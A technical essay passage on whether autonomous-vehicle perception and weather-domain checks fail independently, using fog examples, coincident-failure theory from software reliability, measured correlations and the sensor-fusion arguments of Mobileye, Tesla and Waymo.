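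Nine is probably an undercount because some crashes are missing. The count also doesn't show whether the check's miss rate is high or low, because the number of successful warnings is unknown. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode since July 2024, which would give crashes per mile with FSD engaged. It didn't ask for a breakdown by weather, so the mileage alone would not show how far FSD drives in fog, glare or dust.

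## What independence means, how much is needed and how to show it

A manufacturer can't get the conditional miss rate from crash reports. The cheapest alternative is to test perception and the domain check separately and multiply their failure rates. Some arguments for combining sensors also multiply failure rates this way. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent.

### Independence overall and within each kind of weather

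Of the time a vehicle spends in fog that its domain excludes, let *p* be the share in which task perception fails, *q* the share in which the domain check raises no alarm, and *j* the share in which both happen. The failures are independent if *j* = *pq*. The conditional miss rate, *j*/*p*, then equals *q*, so the check is no more likely to miss the fog when perception has failed than at any other time. If the failures tend to coincide, *j* is larger than *pq* and the conditional miss rate is higher than *q*.

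If the failures of perception and the check are conditionally independent given the weather, multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which both fail within each kind of weather, but may not do so for all weather taken together. Suppose that perception and the check each fail 1% of the time in 90% of fog and 50% of the time in the other 10%, and that their failures are independent within each type of fog.

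| | Share of fog | Each fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fog | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Difficult fog | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All fog | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If perception and the check failed independently, both would fail in 0.35% of the fog (5.9% × 5.9%). The true joint rate is 2.5%, about seven times higher. The check misses 5.9% of the fog overall, but about 43% of the fog in which perception fails. This happens even though neither function interferes with the other, because 85% of perception's failures occur in difficult fog, where the check misses half the time.

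The usual measure of such dependence is the correlation between the failures:

*ρ* = (*j* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)·*q*(1 − *q*))

It is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the two functions always fail together. In this example it is 0.39.

An engineer who knew about both types of fog could multiply the two functions' miss rates within each type, weight the results by how common each type is, and get the right answer. But real fog has no agreed list of types. "Difficult fog" might include a backlit kind that makes both functions fail and a night-time kind that affects neither, and multiplying within it would again give the wrong answer. Some shared causes are also missing from any weather record, such as a greasy windscreen or a gap in the training data. Possenti and colleagues warn that detectors designed for single faults may miss compound ones, so a miss rate measured in fog with a clean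 lens may not hold with a scratched one.

### Inputs that are hard for both

The same problem came up in aviation software in the 1980s. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why it was unrealistic to expect programs written by several teams, working without contact, to fail independently. Engineers had hoped for this independence because it would mean that a majority vote among the programs would almost never be wrong.

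They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might have written. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, which makes it a measure of how difficult that input is. If two teams really do work separately, the probability that both programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

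where E is the average and Var the variance. The term (E[*θ*])² is the answer from multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, so the true joint rate is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. In the fog example, *θ* is 0.01 or 0.5, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.49², or 2.16%. Adding the 0.35% from the multiplication gives the 2.5% in the table.

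A low failure rate therefore doesn't imply independence. Two very good functions that failed only in the same rare haze would not be independent, whereas two poor ones would be if each failed half the time in every kind of fog. The error from multiplying failure rates can be largest for good functions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, in which every program correctly handles the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. A program fails 0.58% of the time on average, but two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often as multiplication predicts.

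Adding programs helps less than one would expect. For one plausible distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to fail less than once in a billion runs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, extra programs make the vote more likely to fail. Voting among camera networks would have this problem in fog so dense that most networks miss the car.

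Littlewood and colleagues also describe the best-known experiment on the question, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were far too common for the programs to have been failing independently. Separate development still helped, because groups of three programs that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is poor evidence for any particular system. Hiring a second supplier to write a vehicle's domain check may well reduce joint failures, then, but the size of the reduction would have to be measured.

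### Designs with different weaknesses

Perception and the domain check have different jobs, so an input that is hard for one need not be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Applied to a vehicle, perception has one difficulty function, *θ*ₚ(*x*), and the check has another, *θ*꜀(*x*). For a given *x* the probability that both fail is the product of the two, and averaging over *x* gives

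E[*θ*ₚ*θ*꜀] = E[*θ*ₚ]·E[*θ*꜀] + Cov(*θ*ₚ, *θ*꜀)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same conditions are hard for both functions. It is negative if conditions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than independent functions would.

Suppose the vehicle in the fog example gets a new check that misses 20% of the ordinary fog but only 1% of the difficult fog. It misses 18% of fog overall, three times as much as the old check. But the conditional miss rate falls from 43% to 3.9%, because the new check works well where perception fails. A manufacturer that compared the two checks by their overall miss rates would wrongly choose the old one.

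Denser fog is harder to see through but easier to recognise, which is a physical reason to hope for negative covariance in fog. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues allows a rough test, because they recorded both the detector's and the monitor's outcome on each image. In light fog, their image-statistics monitor accepted about 60% of all images and 63% of those on which the detector failed. It accepted 22% and 24% in medium fog, and 5% and 4% in heavy fog. The failures were therefore close to independent within each density. They remain so when the three densities are mixed in equal parts, with the monitor accepting about 29% of all images and about 29% of those on which the detector failed.

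That is nearly perfect independence, and the monitor would still be a poor safeguard, because it misses more than a quarter of the failures. Independence only makes the conditional miss rate equal to *q*, which has to be low as well. (Many of the detector's failures had nothing to do with the fog.)

Littlewood and colleagues considered negative covariance possible but saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They were writing mainly about programs that perform the same task, so their caution applies less to a fog detector. It still applies to backlit haze or dust at night, where the covariance could easily be positive. They also point out that these models describe averages over programs that teams might have written, while a vehicle carries one particular pair. For a finished pair, the equation keeps the same form, but a record of 0 for success and 1 for failure on each input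 replaces each difficulty function, and engineers have to measure the covariance between the two records.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often represent all shared causes by a single number. The beta factor, *β*, is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicate. If two identical components each fail with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is roughly

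*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

For similar pieces of hardware, engineers commonly use values between about 1% and 10%, which they may take from a checklist that gives credit for measures such as physical separation and different designs. The method stops people from simply squaring *p*. It works reasonably well when the shared causes, such as power supply failures, occur at a steady rate.

Fog is different because the share of difficult fog varies by place and season. The table uses the same two functions as the original fog example and changes only that share.

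| Share of difficult fog | Each fails | Both fail | Conditional miss rate | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 43% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 48% | 0.43 |

A manufacturer that measured *β* in a region with little difficult fog would get 0.16, which would be much too low for a foggier valley. All three values are far above the range that engineers use for hardware. *β* also doesn't show which conditions are dangerous, since there is no dependence in ordinary fog.

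The beta factor can't represent negative covariance either, because its lowest value is zero. It would give no credit to the check that works best where perception fails. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture joint failures whose probability varies from input to input, and used a function over the inputs instead.

### Why a small correlation matters

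In the beta-factor formula, the term *βp* dominates once *p* is small, so making each component more reliable reduces the probability of joint failure roughly in proportion to *p* rather than *p*². Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, worked out what this means for testing.

They began with the cost of testing perception directly. In 2019 German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres. By their estimate, a manufacturer would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show that perception meets a standard at least ten times stricter than that, and labelling them would cost over €1.1 trillion.

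If two independent channels each fail with probability *p*, and the system fails only when both do, the system fails with probability *p*². To show that the system fails at most once in a trillion images, the manufacturer then has to show only that each channel fails at most once in a million. In the paper's most favourable case, this reduces the number of images needed from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million.

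If the failures are correlated, rearranging the definition of *ρ* for two channels with the same failure probability gives

*p*_system = *ρ*·*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² ≈ *ρ*·*p* + *p*²

If *ρ* = 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, then *p*² is one in a trillion, but *ρp* is one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times larger. The system is therefore only about 100 times as reliable as a single channel. Improving both channels doesn't raise that factor, because *p*² is already negligible and *ρp* falls in proportion to *p*. The amount of test data needed also falls by a factor of 100 at most, which leaves at least 15 billion images. Gottschalk and colleagues add that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

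The conclusion is less pessimistic for a domain check, whose job is to catch most of perception's failures. Dividing the formula by *p* gives a conditional miss rate of about *ρ* + *p*, so a correlation of 0.01 would permit a rate not much above 1%, which would be excellent for such a check.

This shortcut requires both functions to fail equally often, however. In the general case, the conditional miss rate is

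*q* + *ρ*·√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/*p*)

Suppose perception fails in 0.1% of foggy driving and the check misses 5% of it. If the correlation between these failures is 0.1, the check misses 74% of the cases in which perception fails. With such unequal failure rates, the correlation can't exceed 0.14 even if the check misses every one of those cases. A safety case that reports only a low correlation may therefore be describing a check that misses most of perception's failures.

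A low correlation is also expensive to prove. With *N* paired observations, an estimate of a correlation near zero has an uncertainty of about 1/√*N*. To gain the full benefit of squaring, *ρ* must be no larger than *p*, which is the square root of the tolerable system failure rate, *p*_tol. The manufacturer therefore needs about *z*²/*p*_tol pairs, where *z* depends on the confidence required. For a tolerable rate of one in a million and 95% confidence, Gottschalk and colleagues' figures give about 2.7 million pairs. Testing the whole system directly, without seeing a failure, takes about 3 million. Redundancy saves almost no testing unless someone takes the independence on trust. (An argument that one channel is possibly perfect, meaning that it may have no faults at all, avoids the correlation altogether.)

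### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured *ρ* for pairs of small neural networks that classified images. The images came from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of animals and machines. The researchers varied whether the two networks in a pair shared training images, architecture and the method of setting initial weights.

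| Training images | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| None in common | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation. Using separate training images lowered it, but the networks trained that way were also less accurate.

The researchers then looked for conditional independence by sorting the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, which was still too high for independence. In the most certain group, it was 0.99 or higher. Errors are presumably rare in this group, but they are especially troublesome for a runtime monitor because both networks are wrong and have high confidence scores.

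Training the networks to make different mistakes could also make them less accurate. On the letters, the strongest version of this training pushed the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A milder version brought the correlation to about 0.5 and made the pair's combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate.

In a toy version of a vehicle with several sensors, five networks each received the same three-dimensional digit projected from a different angle. The different views reduced the average correlation to about 0.25, but all five networks were still wrong on about 3% of the digits. That is roughly 20 times the rate expected if they were independent, which is the product of their individual error rates, or about 0.13%.

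These are early results on small collections of simple images. All the networks performed the same task, none of the images contained fog, and five views of a digit differ much less than a camera and a radar do. The paper states that its findings don't transfer directly to such sensors. The experiments are good evidence that separate training doesn't produce independence, but 0.6 is not an estimate of the correlation between perception and a domain check.

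Later work on driving data covers parts of the question. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) ran an academic lidar object detector on 84 minutes of recorded driving and found three misses that could have led to serious injury. The misses lasted 17 frames in total, or about 12 missed frames per hour of driving. The detector found about 90% of objects. The study did not pair it with a domain check.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a camera detector with a lidar detector object by object, and relates their disagreements to each object's attributes. Measuring dependence requires pairing the detectors' outcomes for each object in this way. But disagreements show only the cases in which one detector could have corrected the other's error. When fog hides a car from both detectors, they agree, so counting joint misses requires a separate record of where the car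 was.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

A vehicle may have several monitors, each covering one assumption behind its safety proof. Ruchkin and colleagues combine the monitors' probabilities into one probability that the proof currently applies. If the proof requires both visibility above 150 metres and a correctly calibrated camera, the simplest rule multiplies the two probabilities. If it requires only one of two sensors to work, the combined probability is the sum of the two probabilities minus their product.

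Both rules rely on assumptions about dependence. The researchers assume that violations of the separate assumptions are independent for any given value of the combined confidence. They describe this as roughly true in their experiments and as "conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations", but fog is such a cause.

The effect of a shared cause, though, depends on whether both functions must work or only one. In the fog example, each function works 94.1% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities as if the functions were independent gives an 88.5% probability that both work, which is safely below the true 90.7%. The same assumption gives a 99.7% probability that at least one works, which is above the true 97.5%. The researchers' warning therefore fits redundant sensors, where a shared cause leads to overconfidence, but it seems to be the wrong way round for two assumptions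 that must both hold.

Fog can also make the "and" rule unsafe by corrupting the monitors themselves. If backlit haze raises both monitors' outputs, their product is too high. The method assumes that each monitor contains all the relevant information about its own assumption. This is doubtful for a vehicle, because a fog warning from one monitor is a good reason to trust a camera monitor less.

The method did well in two simulations, one of an underpowered car climbing a hill and the other of an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Each simulation had two monitors joined by "and". For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82 at separating safe from unsafe situations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separate monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and a rule learned from joint records of both scored 0.92. The results are useful for combining monitors, but neither simulation included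 weather or redundant sensors, so they don't test the case in which the dependence is dangerous.

### How low the conditional miss rate has to be

A domain check doesn't need full independence, only a conditional miss rate low enough for the risk that the manufacturer is prepared to accept.

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) takes one severe accident per 100,000 hours as the standard of a human driver. Suppose a manufacturer allots a tenth of that rate, or one severe accident per million hours, to perception failures outside the domain that the check misses. If perception fails there once per 1,000 hours of driving, and one undetected failure in 100 causes a severe accident, the check can miss up to 10% of these failures. If perception fails there once per 100 hours, the limit is 1%.

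Many perception failures cause no accident because nothing is in the way. Popov and colleagues model this masking effect and conclude that the permitted rate of perception failure can be higher than the target accident rate, although the requirement is still strict. They note that overlooked hazards may be harder to recognise than others and may last for different lengths of time, but they leave this out of the model. This could matter a great deal in fog, where a broken-down lorry without lights is both harder to detect and more dangerous than a moving car.

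### A test that records both outcomes

Li and colleagues define an assumption as something that evidence could refute, and a claim of independence should meet that standard. Separate test reports for perception and the check can't refute a claim of independence. The table shows the expected results of a joint test on 10,000 unrelated scenes in the original fog example.

| | Check raises an alarm | Check raises no alarm |
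|---|---|---|
| Perception works | 9,071 | 339 |
| Perception fails | 339 | 251 |

Two separate reports would each list 590 failures. Only the joint record shows that both failed in 251 scenes, which gives a conditional miss rate of 43% (251/590).

For each scene, the test needs reference measurements of the other road users' positions and the visibility, taken with instruments that the fog does not affect. The test should also record when any alarm sounded, so that late alarms don't count as successes. Popov and colleagues similarly treat hazards that a system recognises late as a separate state, with its own risk of an accident.

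The record also needs a severity grade. A missed car 30 metres ahead in the vehicle's lane and a missed parked car across the road are both perception failures, but without grading, a check that catches only the harmless kind would score well. *MTBF Model for AVs* grades misses by the injury they could cause. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) estimates how risky a failure is for the driving task. Its method generates a plausible version of the scene from what perception reported and what is known about its faults, then compares the distributions of driving costs in that scene and the perceived one.

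The number of perception failures required is modest. If the true conditional miss rate were 5%, the probability that the check caught all of *n* independent failures would be 0.95ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 failures without a miss support a conditional miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A 10% limit requires 29 such failures, and a 1% limit requires 299. If the check misses one failure, the manufacturer needs 93 in total to support the 5% limit.

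Gottschalk and colleagues used millions of pairs because they set out to prove a correlation small enough to justify squaring a tiny failure rate, which is much more demanding than testing the domain check. That test can also start from perception's failures. Engineers can drive in fog where these failures are common, or create such fog in a hall, instead of waiting for rare failures in ordinary traffic.

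The failures must be independent of one another. The 17 missed frames in the lidar recordings came from three events, so they count as three failures at most. Gottschalk and colleagues treat images taken 10 metres apart as probably unrelated. That may be reasonable for the objects in view but not for the weather, since one fog bank can extend for many kilometres. Fifty-nine failures from a single foggy morning would amount to little more than one observation. An update to perception or the check would also restart the count if, as Littlewood and colleagues advise, a corrected program is treated as a new one.

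Which fog the failures come from matters even more than how many there are. Suppose engineers test the vehicle from the original example and collect all 59 failures in ordinary fog, where the check misses 1%. They have a 55% chance of seeing no misses, and would then report a conditional miss rate below 5% for a vehicle whose true rate is 43%. For the sample to match failures on the road, about 50 of the 59 would have to come from difficult fog, although it makes up only a tenth of the fog the vehicle drives through.

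## Whether combining cameras, lidar and radar restores independence

Engineers who want perception and the domain check to fail separately often propose adding another kind of sensor, such as radar. In bad weather, the added sensor can keep task perception working, which requires a sensor that the weather barely affects, or it can detect the bad weather, which requires one that reacts to it.

Radar does the first job well in fog. Fog barely affects it, so it can still find the car ahead, but for the same reason its data look much as they would on a clear day. Lidar is closer to the opposite. It may lose the car, but the echoes that droplets send back from empty air are a direct sign of fog. (The lidar's own software may filter these echoes out.)

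A sensor that helps only perception can make a vehicle safer without improving its domain check. Suppose a camera-only vehicle's perception fails during 100 hours of bad weather, and the check misses 20 of them. Adding radar keeps perception working in 90 of those hours. The other 10 are hours of extremely heavy rain, and the check misses 5 of them. The conditional miss rate has risen from 20% to 50%, but the time in which both functions fail has fallen from 20 hours to 5.

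### Disagreement as a domain check

A vehicle can try to get both benefits by comparing its sensors. If the radar detects a car where the camera detects an empty road, one of them is wrong, and bad conditions are a possible reason. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor that makes this kind of comparison on a model vehicle. One network produces a list of objects from a camera, and another does the same from a lidar. The monitor shows a green flag if the lists are consistent, a red flag if they are not, and a black flag if data are missing.

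A red flag doesn't show which sensor is wrong. This may be acceptable for a domain check, because slowing down or handing over to a driver can be the right response whichever sensor is at fault. But to keep driving on the remaining sensors, the vehicle has to identify the faulty one.

Green flags are the bigger problem, since two empty lists are also consistent. Suppose two sensors each miss a share *m* of the objects around the vehicle, independently of each other. They disagree about a share

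2*m*(1 − *m*)

of the objects. This is 18% when each sensor misses 10% of the objects, and it is also 18% when each misses 90%. Disagreement is highest when each sensor misses half the objects, and falls again as both go blind.

Real data have a similar pattern. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* compares a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 objects whose true positions were known. The second and third columns below come from its results, and the last column follows from them.

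| Distance | Only one detector finds the object | Neither finds it | Share of the camera's misses that lidar also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 24% | 5% | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 34% | 20% | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 35% | 35% | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 23% | 58% | 76% |

Beyond 50 metres, the detectors disagreed slightly less often than they did within 10 metres, but the share of objects that both missed was 11 times higher. A check based only on the disagreement rate would have rated the two zones about the same.

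Across all distances, both detectors missed the same 31% of objects, whereas they would have shared only 21% if their misses had been independent. The camera detector's misses include objects that it detected but located too inaccurately to count as a match. The dependence comes at least partly from distance and from how few lidar points an object returns. The study doesn't break down its results by weather, but fog would add another shared cause.

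The results also suggest a better check than counting every disagreement. Both detectors found 89% of cars that were closer than 30 metres and returned at least 50 lidar points, so a check could track only those cars and raise an alarm if the camera suddenly began to miss many of them. But in thick fog, fewer cars would return 50 points, and the check would run out of cars to compare.

Disagreement between sensors works much better as a check if the condition affects only one of them. If radar always misses 5% of objects, independently of the camera, then disagreement rises from 14% to 86% as the camera's misses rise from 10% to 90%. But the check still works only when there is an object to detect. On an empty road in fog, camera and radar both correctly report no car, and the first disagreement may be over the broken-down lorry that the vehicle has to avoid. Guard rails and signposts could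 serve as reference objects on such a road, if both sensors can normally detect them.

### The case for separate subsystems

Intel and Mobileye, the driver assistance company it bought in 2017, have made the best-known argument for separating the sensors. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, objects to the usual practice of feeding cameras, radar and lidar into a single channel. Such a channel is designed to rely on every sensor, so mud on the front camera may disable all of it. Weast proposes one subsystem that can drive safely with cameras alone and another that can do so with radar and lidar. If either becomes unavailable, the other continues to drive.

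The separation is also meant to make testing affordable. Weast sets a goal of 10 million hours between sensing failures that could lead to a crash. Showing this for a single channel would take at least 10 million hours of driving without such a failure. If each of two subsystems fails only once in 10,000 hours, however, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles could test each subsystem in a few months. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of 50,000 hours between injury crashes, it is 2,000 times.)

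The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, which Weast assumes. Suppose instead that each subsystem fails only during the 1% of driving time with the worst weather, and that the failures are independent within that time. Each subsystem still fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, but that is now once in 100 hours of bad weather. Both then fail in the same hour once in 10,000 hours of bad weather, or once in a million hours of driving. That is 100 times as often as the multiplication gives, and ten times as often as the goal allows.

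Even if the failures are independent, how long they last matters. If mud blinds the cameras for eight hours at a time, the radar–lidar subsystem has eight hours in which to fail. With the same failure rates, a brief failure of that subsystem would coincide with blinded cameras about once in 12.5 million hours, which only just meets the goal.

Fog degrades cameras and lidar together, so Weast's second subsystem, which combines lidar and radar, helps in fog only if it can drive safely on radar alone. Weast's objection to a channel that relies on three sensors applies equally to this subsystem, which relies on two.

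### Approximate independence

Mobileye's formal safety model uses a weaker condition than full independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call two failures *r*₁ and *r*₂ "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

P(*r*₁ and *r*₂) ≤ *c*·P(*r*₁)·P(*r*₂)

The two fail together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. When *c* = 1, they fail together no more often than independent systems would. In the bad-weather example above, *c* is 100.

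The design has three subsystems that each judge whether the current situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. A miss is when the system considers a dangerous situation safe, and a ghost is when it considers a safe situation dangerous. The system misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most *p*, and any two miss together with probability at most *cp*², then the system misses with probability at most 3*cp*², because there are three possible pairs. The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total probability of error is at most 6*cp*².

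To keep this total below one in a billion per hour with *c* = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of error no more than about once in 77,000 hours. With *c* = 100, the figure rises only to about 775,000 hours, because it grows with the square root of *c*. Most of the saving therefore remains even when dependence is fairly strong, which is an advantage over Weast's version of the argument.

The value of *c* is hard to establish. Any two subsystems meet the definition for some value of *c*. Two that always fail together meet it with *c* = 1/*p*, and the bound then gives no benefit from having more than one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues neither give nor measure a value for *c*. To establish *c* = 100 by counting failures in ordinary driving, engineers would have to show that two subsystems miss the same danger less than about once in 6 billion hours. That would take more testing than the method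 was meant to avoid, so the value has to come from physics or from tests in the weather that causes joint failures.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a physical argument for independence. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake harmless metal objects for obstacles, whereas cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow cause errors in both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts, because particles in the air reflect its pulses. Because the model counts misses and ghosts separately, approximate independence would still be likely.

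The measurements on the German airfield contradict this for lidar. All three lidars lost targets in fog, including the one that produced almost no ghosts, so lidar can miss objects in fog just as a camera does.

### Two blinded sensors can outvote a third

A shared cause is especially harmful when the sensors are combined by majority vote. Suppose that in a certain fog the camera misses 80% of dangerous situations, the lidar 70% and the radar 5%, and that, given the fog, these misses are independent of one another. The table compares three ways of combining the sensors.

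| Rule | Dangerous situations missed |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 58% |
| Follow the radar alone | 5% |
| React if any sensor reports danger | 2.8% |

The majority rule is more than ten times worse than the radar alone, because the two blinded sensors usually both report a clear road. Reacting to any sensor's report gives the fewest misses, but the vehicle then also brakes for every false detection.

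Even supporters of separate subsystems disagree about how harmful needless braking is. Weast regards it as uncomfortable but not a cause of crashes, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there) can be dangerous at high speed with another car close behind. The second view seems more realistic because many drivers follow too closely, as Weast himself observes.

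Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect a vehicle to slow down in heavy fog, because a subsystem affected by the fog, such as the lidar, can classify high speeds as dangerous. The lidar would then serve as a domain check, and the lower speed would reduce the harm from both misses and ghosts. But the lidar has to detect its own loss of range, and under the majority rule a second subsystem would have to agree. The paper doesn't explain how the lidar could impose a lower speed by itself.

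### The objection that sensors conflict

In an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025), Elon Musk argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this ambiguity increases risk and explains why Waymo's cars can't drive on highways. He added that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to increase safety.

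The highway example was wrong, because Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, according to Futurism. But the question about disagreement is serious, and engineers who favour several channels have asked it too. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ask what a vehicle should do when two different channels disagree. They found little detail on this in the safety reports that General Motors and Waymo had published by then. They also warn that diversity doesn't guarantee safety or availability.

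In their own design, Törngren and colleagues give the two channels unequal roles. A main channel drives, and a simpler "safety supervisor" takes over if the main channel has a critical error, but only to bring the vehicle to a safe state. Detecting the failure is harder than deciding which channel takes over, and they accept that an undetected failure leaves the vehicle in a hazardous state with unknown consequences. They therefore want the two channels to have no common causes of failure.

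A domain check can treat an unexplained disagreement between sensors as a reason to slow down, without determining which sensor is right. This would reduce the system's availability, possibly by a lot if the sensors often disagree in good conditions. A car with only cameras avoids conflicts between sensor types, but has no other sensor that could reveal that a camera is blinded. Some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating fit this description.

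Waymo replies that several kinds of sensor perform better than one. Waymo (2026) wrote in August that more than 200 million miles of driving had shown that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy at scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company found while training its models that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras could be enough to roughly match human drivers. But he argues that weak sensing makes the safety curve flatten out "way too early" to reach a much higher standard (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026).

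Waymo has a commercial interest in this answer, as Tesla has in the opposite one. Better performance from the combination also doesn't show that the sensors fail independently. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes Dolgov as saying that the sensors are "not backups to each other". But in February, Waymo (2026) wrote that lidar and radar in its sixth-generation system provide the necessary redundancy where a camera's view is limited. Both statements can be true if the remaining sensors support slower or more cautious driving. However, Weast's multiplication requires each subsystem to be good enough by itself, and sensors that are not backups to each other don't meet that requirement.

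### Tests in real fog, rain and snow

Tests on recorded data show how much each kind of sensor adds in bad weather. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested how well detectors found saloon cars up to 72 metres ahead in K-Radar, a collection of driving scenes recorded with cameras, lidar and a radar that also measures height. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed cars and false detections. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true outlines, seen from above, overlap by at least half.

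One comparison added lidar to two detectors that combine camera and radar, called CRN and RobuRCDet.

| Weather | CRN, camera and radar | CRN with lidar | RobuRCDet, camera and radar | RobuRCDet with lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9 | 71.1 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 66.3 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 88.6 |
| Rain | 40.0 | 67.1 | 40.9 | 58.3 |
| Sleet | 32.4 | 44.3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Heavy snow | 40.4 | 49.1 | 45.1 | 60.0 |

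Both detectors did better in fog than in normal weather, which can hardly be an effect of the fog. The foggy scenes were probably easier in other ways, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Lidar added about 20 points in fog for both detectors, which is more than one would expect from a sensor that fog affects so strongly. The likely explanation is that the fog was thin enough for lidar to work at these distances, but the results are sorted by type of weather and not by visibility. In heavy snow, lidar added only 9 points to CRN but 15 to RobuRCDet, so the benefit depends on the software as well as the weather. (The comparison also understates what radar can do, because these detectors could not use its height measurements.)

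In a second comparison, Park and colleagues added a camera to two detectors that use lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF. They sorted the recordings by the state of the camera image. In the worst group, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no objects were visible.

| Detector | Clear image | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with a camera, trained together | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
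| L4DR with a camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with a camera, trained together | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with a camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The two rows without a camera are the most relevant to Weast's argument. L4DR and 3D-LRF did not use the image, but they scored 23% and 44% lower, respectively, when it was fully covered than when it was clear. The weather that obscured the image probably degraded the lidar or the radar as well. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups contain different roads and traffic, and only 9 of the 58 recorded sequences are in the worst group. Average precision is not a failure probability, so *c* cannot be calculated from it.

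The experiment partly supports Musk's objection. Both detectors performed worse with a blinded camera than with no camera, and 3D-LRF lost about a third of its score. But the camera caused the harm, and the remedy was to give it less weight when its view was blocked. The "reliability map" in the table does this by estimating how reliable each part of the image is. It removed almost all of the harm when images were fully covered and improved on the lidar–radar detectors when they were partly covered.

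These scores may overstate performance in weather the developers did not anticipate. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that many tests of lidar–radar detectors use the same types of weather for training and testing. A vehicle could do much worse in sleet if its developers had never recorded any.

### Glare, fog and heavy rain

Radar adds the most independence in low sun, because glare doesn't affect it. If the radar tracks a car that the camera misses, that is therefore good evidence that the camera has failed. But radar can't read the colour of a traffic light, and it gets a much weaker echo from a pedestrian than from a car. A vehicle that loses its cameras to glare may be able to follow the car ahead to a safe stop, but not to cross a junction. K-Radar has no category for low sun, so its results don't test any of this.

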